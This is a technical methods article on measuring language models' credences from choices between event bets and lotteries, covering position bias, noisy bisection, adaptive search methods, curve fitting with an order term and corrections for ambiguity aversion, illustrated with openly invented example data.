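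But an ordinary position bias would produce the same results. If GPT-4o slightly preferred the car to 3,000 dollars, but by less than the advantage it gave the first option, it would still answer "A" in both orders at that sum and choose consistently at the other two. Averaging the orders would also improve the fit, because it cancels the bias. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which we know whether the model has a reason to prefer one option.

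In Foster's game, one player, Row, earns more when the two players' actions match, and the other, Column, earns more when they don't. In the symmetric version, Row has no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, all reasoning before they answered, each chose the first-listed action in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360 replies. When Foster made one of Row's prizes four times as large, all six models chose the action that could win it in at least 95% of replies, even though half the time he listed that action second.

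The models' written reasoning also fits the placeholder explanation. Foster searched it for the word "arbitrary" and its variants. In the symmetric version, these words appeared in more than 95% of Qwen3.8's and Nemotron's replies as Row and in 30% to 41% of the other models' replies. With the largest prize, the figures fell to 70% for Qwen3.8, 36% for Nemotron and about 1% or less for the rest. Nemotron was the only model that nearly always chose the first-listed action as Column whatever the prize, and it described the choice as arbitrary in about nine in ten of its replies in that role.

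Another of Foster's tasks suggests why models need a default choice for ties. He told them to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. When the probability was one half, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, all six models almost always chose the more likely letter when they reasoned. A model that can't randomize has to settle ties another way, and taking the first option is a simple rule.

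The placeholder explanation does much worse for immediate answers. With a prize twice as large as in the symmetric version, and a base prize of 100 dollars, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 480 of its immediate replies as Row. When it reasoned about the same choices, it picked the action with the large prize 99.8% of the time. The order of the actions therefore outweighed a difference in prizes that the model nearly always acted on when it could reason. A matching probability should measure credences, and a model can fail to work out which option is better without having equal credences. So even if Gemma was indifferent because it hadn't noticed the difference without reasoning, that indifference wouldn't show that its credences were equal.

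A letter bias can also be mistaken for indifference. In Nemotron's immediate answers, the letters used as labels mattered most. Across the whole game, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Yet averaged over all versions of the prompt, it chose Row's action with the large prize 52% to 54% of the time, however large the prize was. An experimenter who equates a 50–50 average with indifference would conclude that the options were nearly tied in every version of the game. Swapping the order of the two options can't separate a letter bias from a preference for the first position if the first option is always labeled A and the second B.

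The evidence mostly supports Mazeika and colleagues when a model reasons and the options are really tied. In other cases, if a model picks the option in the same position in both orders, this shows only that the difference between the options is smaller than the effect of position. In the hypothetical example above, the matching probability could then be anywhere within a range of ten percentage points.

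### What wording and written reasoning change

Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment with two other prompts. One listed the portfolios in a compact format, and the other replaced phrases such as "choose" and "options" with close equivalents. These changes moved the point of indifference considerably in some models. For example, Ministral 3 8B's fitted preferences imply that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20% needs a return of 9.1% with the original prompt, but 6.4% with the compact one, to be equally preferred to a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. For Gemma 4, the required return is between 6.4% and 6.6% with all three prompts.

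Wording also changed the slope and the position bias, and no wording was best for every model. Qwen3 8B's slope fell from 0.31 to 0.19 with the close equivalents. With the compact format, Ministral's score for treating identical portfolios equally rose from 0.09 to 0.72, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.80 to 0.49.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were more stable. The utilities they fitted correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different labels, and prompts with typing errors, and correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. However, a high correlation mainly shows that a model values outcomes in a similar pattern each time, and a single matching probability can still shift by several percentage points.

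Adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. When Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both others, the log-odds between the original two shifted in every model. Both Claude models scored about 0.5 on the index for this test, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.1. An experimenter might want to add "no preference" as a third answer, so that the model needn't use a letter as a placeholder. Buchanan and Foster didn't test that answer, but their result suggests that adding it could affect how the model chooses between the other two.

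Letting a model reason might seem the natural cure for position bias. Buchanan and Foster tried it with four small models, telling them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives the bias toward the first option in logits, then the size of the bias divided by the slope, which expresses it in percentage points of return:

| Model | Bias, immediate | Bias, with reasoning | Bias ÷ slope, immediate | Bias ÷ slope, with reasoning |
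|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Reasoning made the slopes steeper, so some growth in the raw bias would have been harmless. But the bias grew by more than the slope in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. This is likely because a model often starts its reasoning with the first option, writes something in its favor, and then writes a conclusion that makes the final letter almost certain.

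These models have only eight or nine billion parameters, and Foster's larger ones did better when their options clearly differed. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stopped following position in the unequal games. But all six of his models followed it almost perfectly as Row in the symmetric game, although Qwen3.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed it much less closely as Column. Reasoning can help a model identify the better of two options, but it gives the model no basis for choosing between equally good ones.

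### How often a series of choices has a single switch

A model with a steady credence should switch at most once, from the event bet to the lottery, as the lottery's chance of winning rises. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this on problems with known answers in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

For each problem, the model was given a table of past cases, each with a positive or negative outcome, and asked about a new case. The cases had zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, depending on the difficulty. The correct probability of a positive outcome took 49 values from 2% to 98%. Each table came in five random row orders, which made 245 problems at each level of difficulty.

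For every problem, the model decided whether to label the new case positive under nine different pairs of costs. Let *p* be its credence in a positive outcome. A positive label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, and a negative label has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. The positive label is better when *p* exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

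If a false positive costs 7 and a false negative costs 3, this threshold is 70%. Labeling the case positive is then like preferring a bet on the outcome to a 70% lottery. The nine thresholds ran from 10% to 90%, and the model answered each question separately. These are the percentages of series that were consistent with a single threshold:

| Model | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
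| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, no reasoning | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Nine random answers would pass only about 2% of the time, because only ten of the 512 possible series have no switch or a single switch in the right direction, so even Qwen's result is far from random. A model with a steady credence can still make an extra switch. If its choices follow a logistic curve with a matching probability of 0.45, about 85% of series will pass with a slope of 20, and about half with a slope of 10.

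Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model switched in the right place. Sun and colleagues used one prompt for all the decisions, and a constant bias toward one answer would move the switch without adding a second one. GPT-5.5's series were orderly, but they could still have switched in the wrong place.

Sun and colleagues therefore compared each probability at which the model switched between the bet and the lottery with a probability it had reported in a separate conversation, under a quadratic scoring rule. In theory the two should agree. The penalty under that rule is twice the loss from using the reported probability to make decisions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the best probability to report is also the best one to use for those decisions.

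The two measures agreed fairly closely for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when those models reasoned, but less closely for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's choices and reports diverged more, even on the easy problems. For most models, both measures became more erratic as the number of features increased.

This comparison probably makes the weaker models look better than they are. It includes only series that passed the single-switch test, which leaves out more than half of Qwen's series on the hardest problems. It is also coarse, because a switch between the 40% and 50% thresholds doesn't show where in that interval the credence lies. The correct probabilities were also less clear-cut on the harder problems. Sun and colleagues made the outcome depend on how many features a case had, but a model could reasonably consider only past cases with exactly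 the same features. When they scored decisions by that standard instead, the average loss on the hardest problems fell by 25%.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.5's errors came from judging the probability or from acting on it. They gave the model its own reported probability without the table of cases and asked it to decide. With reasoning, it always made the decision that the probability implied. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7% of the time, about as often as when it worked from the table. Unless the model was ignoring the number in the prompt, much of its inconsistency came from making the decision. Weighing two unequal costs is harder than comparing two chances of the same prize, so a choice between an event bet and a lottery may produce fewer of these errors.

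## Estimating the matching probability from noisy choices

Bisection is the quickest way to find a matching probability. The experimenter starts with a 50% lottery and keeps the upper half of the range if the model takes the event bet, or the lower half if it takes the lottery. The next lottery is set at the midpoint of the remaining range.

This works perfectly if every choice agrees with the model's credence. Because choices vary near indifference, some of them will not.

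### How bisection goes wrong

Suppose the matching probability is 0.62 and the choice curve is logistic with a slope of 20. If every choice is correct, bisection starts with these five lotteries:

| Step | Lottery's chance | Correct choice | Probability of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | event bet | 8% |
| 2 | 75% | lottery | 7% |
| 3 | 62.5% | lottery | 48% |
| 4 | 56.25% | event bet | 24% |
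| 5 | 59.375% | event bet | 37% |

The model makes all five choices correctly in only about 21% of runs, but many of the errors have little effect on the estimate. A wrong choice at 62.5% sends the search into the range just above that value, and later choices usually keep it near the bottom of that range, about half a percentage point from the truth.

An error in the first two steps is much worse, because bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. A wrong choice at 50% keeps the estimate below 0.50, and a wrong choice at 75% keeps it above 0.75. About 15% of runs contain one of these errors and end at least 0.12 from the truth.

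A failed run can look orderly. If the model wrongly takes the 50% lottery in the first choice, the remaining lotteries have chances of 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, all well below the matching probability. The model then correctly takes the event bet almost every time, and the search ends just under 0.50. The only sign of the error is a string of identical choices that moves the estimate to the edge of the remaining range. An experimenter who sees this should offer the lottery at that edge again.

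The width of the final range in a bisection search depends only on the number of choices, so a narrow range is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. If a model answered at random, seven choices would still produce a range less than one percentage point wide, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model took the event bet every time, the search would converge on 1.

### A binary search on a model's time preferences

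In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used bisection to measure how models weigh money now against money later. They started from a psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum after a delay. For each choice, they fixed the smaller sum and the delay, then varied the larger sum for up to 20 steps to find the amount at which the model switched from one option to the other.

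Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at a temperature of zero. Each model played an adult with a stable job or a person in treatment for heroin addiction, and answered either directly or after brief reasoning. If a model never switched, even when the later sum was 20 times the immediate one, they recorded "no boundary found" instead of a number.

They had to do this often. When Qwen3-4B answered as the adult with a job, it had a boundary for 26 of the 27 choices if it answered immediately, but for only 10 if it reasoned first. When it answered as the person in treatment, those counts were 24 and 3. Qwen3-8B had a boundary for between 8 and 13 choices in each condition. In its reasoning, Qwen3-4B justified taking 19 dollars today over 380 dollars in 53 days by saying that immediate access to money is useful.

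Recording these failures matters because an average over the boundaries leaves them out. For example, the average for Qwen3-4B when it reasoned as the person in treatment comes from three of the 27 choices.

The boundaries that the search found also need careful interpretation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues converted each one into a discount rate *k*, where a sum *A* after *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) today. When Qwen3-4B answered immediately as the adult with a job, the median rate was 0.018. Its answers to the original 27 questions gave a rate of 0.0025, about a seventh as high. Twenty halvings can locate a switch to within a fraction of a cent, but that precision doesn't explain why the two estimates disagree.

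### Repeating each choice

The simplest remedy is to repeat each choice and follow the majority. With five repetitions in the example above, the probability of a step in the wrong direction falls from 8% to 0.5% at the first lottery and from 7% to 0.3% at the second. Fewer than 1% of runs then go wrong in the first two steps, and seven steps take 35 calls.

Repeating a choice helps much less near indifference. At the 62.5% lottery, five repetitions reduce the probability of a wrong turn only from 48% to 45%, and reducing it to 5% would take more than a thousand. Since a wrong turn there adds only half a point of error, those calls would be wasted. It makes more sense to repeat the first two or three choices many times and the later ones only a few.

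*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) presents a more efficient search. It assumes only that the choice curve never falls, and it looks for a place where the curve is close to a target such as one half. In the paper's tests, this search needed fewer choices than plain repetition when there were at least 1,000 options to search. Two older algorithms did worse than repetition, despite their better theoretical guarantees. An urn of 100 balls gives only 99 lotteries with chances between 0 and 1, so plain repetition is reasonable here.

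A method that assumes so little about the curve needs many choices. With 99 lotteries, the main term in Gretta and Price's formula comes to about 230 choices to find a lottery that the model takes between 40% and 60% of the time. With a slope of 20, such a lottery is within two percentage points of the matching probability. Methods that assume a shape for the curve can do as well with far fewer choices.

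### Searches that can recover from a wrong choice

A staircase moves the lottery's chance by a small step after each choice, down if the model took the lottery and up if it took the event bet. A wrong choice moves it one step in the wrong direction, and later choices bring it back. Once the chance is fluctuating around one level, the experimenter averages the chances offered from then on.

The staircase keeps jumping past the matching probability if its steps are large, and takes a long time to reach it if they are small. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's 1951 method, stochastic approximation, starts with a large step and divides it by the number of choices made so far. In theory the best first step is 2/*s*, where *s* is the slope. For a slope of 20, the steps are 10 points, 5 points, 3.3 points and so on. But the experimenter doesn't know the slope in advance, and shrinking steps make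 the search slow to recover from a bad starting point. With the steps above, a search that starts at 0.50 needs at least 31 choices to reach a matching probability of 0.90.

Probabilistic bisection, which Michael Horstein introduced in 1963, keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the matching probability and never discards part of the range. It offers a lottery whose chance of winning is the median of that distribution. After each choice, it raises the density on the side that the choice favors and lowers it on the other side. If each choice is correct with probability *p*, the method multiplies the density on the favored side by 2*p* and the density on the other side by 2(1 − *p*) (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016, *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*).

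Suppose *p* is 0.8 and all locations are equally likely at first. The model takes the event bet over a 50% lottery, so the upper half now has 80% of the probability and the lower half has 20%. The new median is 0.69. If the model then takes the 69% lottery, the median falls to 0.57. The lower half still has some probability, so later choices can correct the first one if it was wrong. The same three researchers proved in 2013 that the median approaches the true value exponentially fast if *p* is constant.

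For a language model, *p* isn't constant, because it falls to one half as the lottery approaches the matching probability. The method would then treat choices that are nearly coin tosses as 80% reliable. Frazier and colleagues solve this by repeating each choice until one option is far enough ahead. After *n* repetitions, the lead must be at least

√(2*n*(ln(*n* + 1) − ln γ)),

where γ/2 is the largest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict. If γ is 0.2, even unanimous choices take eight repetitions to decide the matter. At the 62.5% lottery in the example, a decision would take about 8,500. The experimenter therefore has to set a limit. Frazier and colleagues point out that getting stuck can be useful, because it means that the search has found the right place.

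Their analysis also shows that the exponential convergence helps little in practice. The error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of calls, so halving it takes at least four times as many calls.

QUEST, a method that Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983 for measuring vision, also updates a distribution over possible thresholds, but it accounts for some choices being more informative than others by using the whole choice curve instead of one fixed accuracy. Suppose the slope is 20 and the model takes the event bet over a 50% lottery. That choice has a probability of 0.92 if the matching probability is 0.62, 0.50 if it is 0.50, and 0.12 if it is 0.40. QUEST multiplies the current probability of each possible matching probability by the chance of the observed choice at that value. Because that chance changes gradually around 0.50, one choice only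 slightly shifts the relative probabilities of values close to 0.50.

The original method then puts the next question at the most likely threshold. In simulations of up to 20 questions, King-Smith and colleagues (1994, *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*) found that the median of the distribution works better than the most likely value, and the mean works best. They also suggest stopping once the distribution is narrow enough, which suits an experimenter who wants the same precision for every event.

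QUEST assumes that separate answers are independent, that the threshold doesn't change, and that the curve has a known shape. Fresh contexts and an unchanged prompt make the first two assumptions reasonable for a language model. The third is less safe because slopes differ greatly between models and prompts. Newer methods such as Psi estimate the slope as well as the threshold, and they choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

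Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated vision tests with 60 to 120 questions. When the curve rose steadily, the Bayesian methods had median errors below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for a fixed set of questions. When the curve rose and then fell, the methods that assumed it only rose all had median errors above 4,000%. Versions that allowed for a fall worked well.

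*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes a related danger in simulated choices between gambles. Picking questions adaptively led to the best estimate faster than picking them at random when the assumed theory of choice was correct, but gave systematically worse results when the simulated chooser followed a different theory. An adaptive method selects questions that would be informative if its assumptions were correct, so it may never include the ones that would expose a mistake in those assumptions.

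### Fitting a curve to a fixed grid

An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing all the lotteries in advance, offering each one many times and fitting a curve to the results. Maximum likelihood estimation fits the curve by finding the matching probability and slope that make the observed choices most probable. Psychologists call using a fixed set of questions the method of constant stimuli. According to *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022), its main advantage is that it covers the full curve.

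The comparison by Chopin and colleagues probably makes a fixed grid look worse than it would be here. They searched for visual thresholds across a very wide range, while a lottery's chance can only be between 0 and 1. They also acknowledge that a more flexible fit would have reduced the grid's bias. All the calls for a fixed grid can run at the same time, while an adaptive method has to wait for each answer. An adaptive method may still be worth using if a model reasons at length and each call is expensive.

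The fit should allow for lapses, which are answers unrelated to the options, for example because the model misread the urn. Suppose the matching probability is 0.62 and the slope is 50. A model that follows the logistic curve would turn down an 83% lottery about three times in 100,000. If a lapse makes it do so once in 200 choices, the fit will make the curve much flatter to account for that one answer. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the usual solution, a curve that levels off slightly short of 0% and 100%. An experimenter with little data can fix the lapse rate at 1% or 2%.

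Using the same prize throughout also makes the fit easier. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tried to estimate beliefs, utilities and sensitivity together from choices with several possible outcomes. The estimates of sensitivity, which corresponds to the slope, were precise, but those of beliefs and utilities were not, because a higher probability and a more attractive outcome can explain the same choice. Adding choices between lotteries with known chances narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. A matching choice avoids this problem because both options pay the same prize.

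### Reading the log-odds directly

If a model answers with a single letter and the developer makes token probabilities available, the experimenter can skip the sampling. One call gives the log-odds of picking the lottery, which forty samples would estimate only roughly. Suppose the log-odds, averaged over both orders, are −1.4 for a 55% lottery and 1.0 for a 67% lottery. The line through these two points has a slope of 2.4/0.12 = 20 and crosses zero at 0.62, so the estimated matching probability is 62%. Testing five lotteries in both orders takes ten calls and shows whether the log-odds fall on a straight line.

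*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows that averaging log-probabilities over all the positions exactly cancels a position bias that adds a fixed amount to the logit of each position, but averaging probabilities does not. Suppose the log-odds of picking a 63% lottery are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. Their average is 0.2, which is the value without the bias. The corresponding probabilities are 77% and 31%, and their average of 54% has log-odds of 0.16.

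This shortcut works only for immediate answers, and the experimenter still has to try other wordings of the prompt.

### Correcting for the order of the options

When choices are sampled, the fit needs a separate term for position bias. A bias that adds *b* to the log-odds of choosing the first option shifts an estimate made from only one option order by *b*/*s*, where *s* is the slope. If *b* is 1 and *s* is 20, the shift is 0.05.

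Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that when a model compares two texts, its choices in one order can't separate a preference from a position bias, but its choices in both orders can. A bias of 1 is realistic. Their estimates imply a bias toward the second text of about 1.1 for GPT-4o mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Biases in choices between bets may differ, but with a slope of 20, a bias of 4.7 would shift an estimate from one order by more than 0.23.

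Pooling equal numbers of choices from the two orders returns the crossing point to the matching probability but flattens the curve. When *b* is 1, a true slope of 20 looks like 15.7 at the crossing point. When *b* is 4.7, the pooled share of lottery choices stays between 45% and 55% for every lottery from 50% to 74%. An experimenter who looked only at the pooled curve would think the model was choosing almost at random, although its choices in each order were nearly certain across most of that range.

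The solution is to keep the orders separate and fit

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*(*q* − *m*) + *bo*,

where *o* is 1 when the lottery comes first and −1 when it comes second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a term of this kind to rank texts from models' comparisons. They show that order-averaged choices generally don't fit the standard model even when the choices in each order do. The order term also helps when the numbers are unequal, for instance because the model refused to answer more often in one order.

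The formula assumes that the bias is the same for every lottery, which isn't always true of language models. Fitting each order separately is a simple check. If the two slopes differ by more than sampling error, the bias varies with the lottery's chance of winning, and the midpoint between the two crossing points is less trustworthy.

### How many choices it takes

The best possible precision follows from two facts about the logistic curve. At the matching probability, each choice is like a coin toss, so the share of lottery choices in *n* independent trials has a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). The curve rises there at a rate of *s*/4. Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error of the matching probability:

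2 / (*s*√*n*).

With a slope of 20, this is 0.02 for 25 choices and 0.01 for 100. With a slope of 10, the same precision requires four times as many choices.

These are best cases, because they assume that every lottery is set at the matching probability, which the experimenter doesn't yet know. The choices must also be independent, so repeats at a temperature of zero don't count.

Repeating one prompt reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of wording. Suppose the matching probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the slope is 20. With 200 well-placed choices on one wording, the sampling error is only 0.007, but the total error is still about 0.04. Dividing the same 200 choices among four wordings reduces the total error to about 0.02. Once the sampling error is small compared with the differences between wordings,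 adding a new wording reduces the total error more than another hundred repetitions would.

### A worked estimate

The data in this example are invented. An experimenter wants a model's matching probability for more than fifteen named storms, and a few trial choices suggest that it is around 0.6. The experimenter picks ten lotteries, avoids round percentages, and offers each one ten times in each order, for a total of 200 calls. The model picks the lottery this many times out of ten:

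| Lottery's chance | Lottery first | Lottery second |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0 | 0 |
| 43% | 1 | 0 |
| 48% | 1 | 0 |
| 53% | 3 | 1 |
| 58% | 5 | 2 |
| 63% | 8 | 3 |
| 68% | 9 | 5 |
| 73% | 10 | 8 |
| 78% | 10 | 9 |
| 83% | 10 | 10 |

The model favors the first option, since it picked the lottery 57 times when the lottery came first and 38 times when the lottery came second. Fitting the formula with the order term gives a matching probability of 0.618, a slope of 21.5 and a position bias of 1.03. For the 63% lottery, these values predict 7.9 lottery choices in the first column and 3.2 in the second, close to the 8 and 3 in the table.

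The standard error of the matching probability is 0.011. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.60 to 0.64. The best-case formula would give a standard error of 0.007 for 200 choices. The grid's is larger because the choices at its two ends were almost certain to go one way and so added little information. About 75 ideally placed choices would have given the same precision.

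If the experimenter had used only one order, the estimate would have been about 0.57 with the lottery first or 0.67 with the lottery second. Both are outside the interval. Pooling the orders and leaving out the bias term gives 0.618 again, but the slope falls to 18.4.

The experimenter can check the estimate by hand, because the lotteries are evenly spaced and the choices go from all event bets to all lotteries. Dividing each row's total by 20 gives the share of lottery choices, and the ten shares add up to 4.75. Multiplying this sum by the spacing of 0.05 gives 0.2375, and subtracting that from 0.855, half a step above the highest lottery, gives 0.6175. This calculation, called the Spearman–Kärber method, finds the average switching point without assuming a logistic curve. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the curve isn't logistic.

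The interval from 0.60 to 0.64 covers only sampling error for this prompt. To include differences between wordings, the experimenter could repeat the grid with several prompts and compute the interval by a bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole prompts at random with replacement, refits the curve each time and records how much the estimate varies.

### When to report that there is no matching probability

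A curve-fitting program will nearly always return a number, so the experimenter needs rules for rejecting it. If the share of lottery choices doesn't rise with the lottery's chance of winning, the experimenter should report that no matching probability was found. In the 200-call design above, a model that answered at random would produce a fitted slope between −2 and 2 in about 95% of runs. The fit would still give a crossing point, possibly a plausible one such as 0.57. An experimenter might require a slope of at least 4, which random answers would almost never produce.

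Chopin and colleagues checked how often each method yields a seemingly real threshold from random answers. With 60 questions, and allowing for curves that fall, the rate was 62.5% for a fixed grid and about 4% for the best adaptive methods. These rates don't carry over to matching probabilities. In their vision tests, random answers look like very poor sight, so a good method puts the threshold at the end of the scale. In a matching task, random answers look like indifference to every lottery and can put the estimate anywhere. Researchers can easily simulate random answers and run them through the full procedure before collecting data.

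The same report is appropriate if the curve clearly crosses one half more than once. A model might take a 55% lottery in 80% of runs, a 65% lottery in 30% and a 75% lottery in 85%. With 20 choices at each lottery, a drop of 50 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. A logistic fit would smooth over the drop and return a single crossing point, and bisection would return whichever crossing it reached first.

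Sometimes the curve never crosses one half. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests for a crossing, and scores a model 1 if its log-odds cross zero as one option gradually changes and 0 if they don't. If a model takes the event bet over every lottery up to 97%, it may have a credence above 0.97, or its choices may not depend on the urn. To tell these apart, the experimenter can offer an urn with only red balls, which makes the prize certain. If the model takes that lottery, the experimenter can fairly report a credence above 0.97. If it still bets on the uncertain event, its choices don't measure a credence.

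When the order of the options determines most of the choices, the experimenter should report the range between the crossing points for the two orders. A model that switches at 0.40 with the lottery first and at 0.84 with the lottery second does respond to the lottery's chance, but reporting only the midpoint of 0.62 would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

An experimenter who measures many events should report how many of them failed these tests. Leaving out the failed events would make the model's choices seem more consistent than they are, and any average would describe only the events on which the model chose consistently.

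## Bias from preferring known chances to unknown ones

A model with ambiguity aversion prefers known chances to unknown ones, so it will accept a slightly worse lottery to avoid betting on the weather. Such a model can have a credence of 0.5 and still switch from the event bet to the lottery at exactly 45%, in both orders and with every wording. Repeating the choice won't reveal this bias, because it shifts every choice toward the lottery.

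### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents his two-urn problem, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the color of the next ball drawn pays 100 dollars. With either urn, most people don't mind which color they bet on, which suggests a credence of one half in each color. Yet many of them would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whether they are betting on red or black.

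Suppose someone is indifferent between a bet on red from the unknown urn and a 40% lottery, and gives the same answer for black. The two matching probabilities add up to 0.8, although one of the colors is certain to come up. Someone who only suspected that the urn was short of red balls would have a low matching probability for red and a high one for black, but ambiguity aversion lowers both. To detect it, the experimenter therefore has to measure the matching probability for the event not happening too.

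### What an event and its complement reveal together

Abdellaoui and colleagues use a model in which the chooser has a range of probabilities for an event, from *lo* to *hi*, and puts a weight *w* on the worst case and 1 − *w* on the best. For a bet on the event, the worst case is *lo*. For a bet against it, the worst case is 1 − *hi*. Writing *m* for the matching probability:

- *m*(E) = *w* × *lo* + (1 − *w*) × *hi*
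- *m*(not E) = *w* × (1 − *hi*) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *lo*)

Adding the two lines and collecting terms gives

*m*(E) + *m*(not E) = 1 + (*hi* − *lo*)(1 − 2*w*).

The two matching probabilities add up to less than 1 if the range has some width and *w* is more than one half. For example, a chooser with a range from 0.5 to 0.7 who considers only the worst case (*w* = 1) has matching probabilities of 0.5 for the event and 0.3 for its complement, for a sum of 0.8. If *w* is exactly one half, the sum is 1 however wide the range is, so a sum of 1 doesn't show that the chooser has a single credence.

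Subtracting the second line from the first gives *lo* + *hi* − 1, and *w* disappears. The midpoint of the range is therefore

(1 + *m*(E) − *m*(not E)) / 2.

In the example, the midpoint is (1 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. But the two matching probabilities don't determine the range or the weight, because a range from 0.4 to 0.8 with a weight of 0.75 also produces 0.5 and 0.3. In a case from Abdellaoui and colleagues, matching probabilities of 0.66 and 0.26 fit both a range from 0.5 to 0.9 with a weight of 0.6 and a range from 0.65 to 0.75 with a weight of 0.9. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.7. The range must be at least as wide as the amount by which the two matching probabilities sum to less than 1, which is 0.08 here.

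The invented hurricane data gave a matching probability of 0.618 for more than fifteen named storms. Suppose another 200 calls give 0.300 for fifteen or fewer. The sum is 0.918, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.659. If each matching probability has a standard error of 0.011, the sum has a standard error of about 0.016, so the shortfall from 1 is too large to be sampling error. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.008 and lies outside the original confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.64.

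A shortfall can have causes other than ambiguity aversion. If the experimenter always lists the lottery first and the model favors the first option, both matching probabilities will be too low by the same amount. The correction still works, because any constant advantage for the lottery cancels in the subtraction.

### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the chooser is equally cautious about betting on the event and betting against it, and understands that the two bets are exact opposites. It also assumes that the value of a bet rises in proportion to its chance of winning. If a model overweighted small chances, for instance, averaging a bet's values at its highest and lowest possible chances of winning might not give the value of a lottery at the corresponding average chance.

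Even when all this holds, the midpoint may not be the number the experimenter wants. Suppose a model's best guess is 0.9, but it gives that guess only 60% of the weight and lets the remaining 40% take any probability from 0 to 1. Its range then runs from 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to 0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94. The correction gives the midpoint, 0.74, which is closer to one half than the best guess is. Economists call this pattern likelihood insensitivity, meaning that the chooser's willingness to bet rises too slowly as an event becomes more likely.

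### Indexes of ambiguity aversion and insensitivity

von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, credit Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) with showing why matching probabilities suit this problem. They measure attitudes to ambiguity without requiring the experimenter to know the chooser's utilities or how the chooser weights known chances.

The indexes of Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker use events with an obvious neutral probability, such as drawing a particular color from an urn with ten colors in unknown proportions. The experimenter plots the matching probabilities *m* against the neutral probabilities *p* and fits a straight line, *m* = *c* + *s* × *p*. The index of insensitivity is 1 − *s*, and the index of ambiguity aversion is 1 − *s* − 2*c*. Both are zero if the matching probabilities equal the neutral ones. If events with neutral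 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have matching probabilities of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.64, the line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.10, so insensitivity is 0.4 and ambiguity aversion is 0.2.

A hurricane season has no such symmetry. Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker (2018) solved this by dividing all the possible outcomes into three events and measuring matching probabilities for each event and each complement. Whatever the chooser's credences are, those in the three events average 1/3 and those in the complements average 2/3, so the experimenter doesn't need to know them. The indexes are:

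- ambiguity aversion = 1 − (average for events) − (average for complements)
- insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (average for complements − average for events)

The table applies them to a model with the straight line above and invented credences about the number of named storms:

| Named storms | Credence | *m*(E) | *m*(not E) | Corrected with the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
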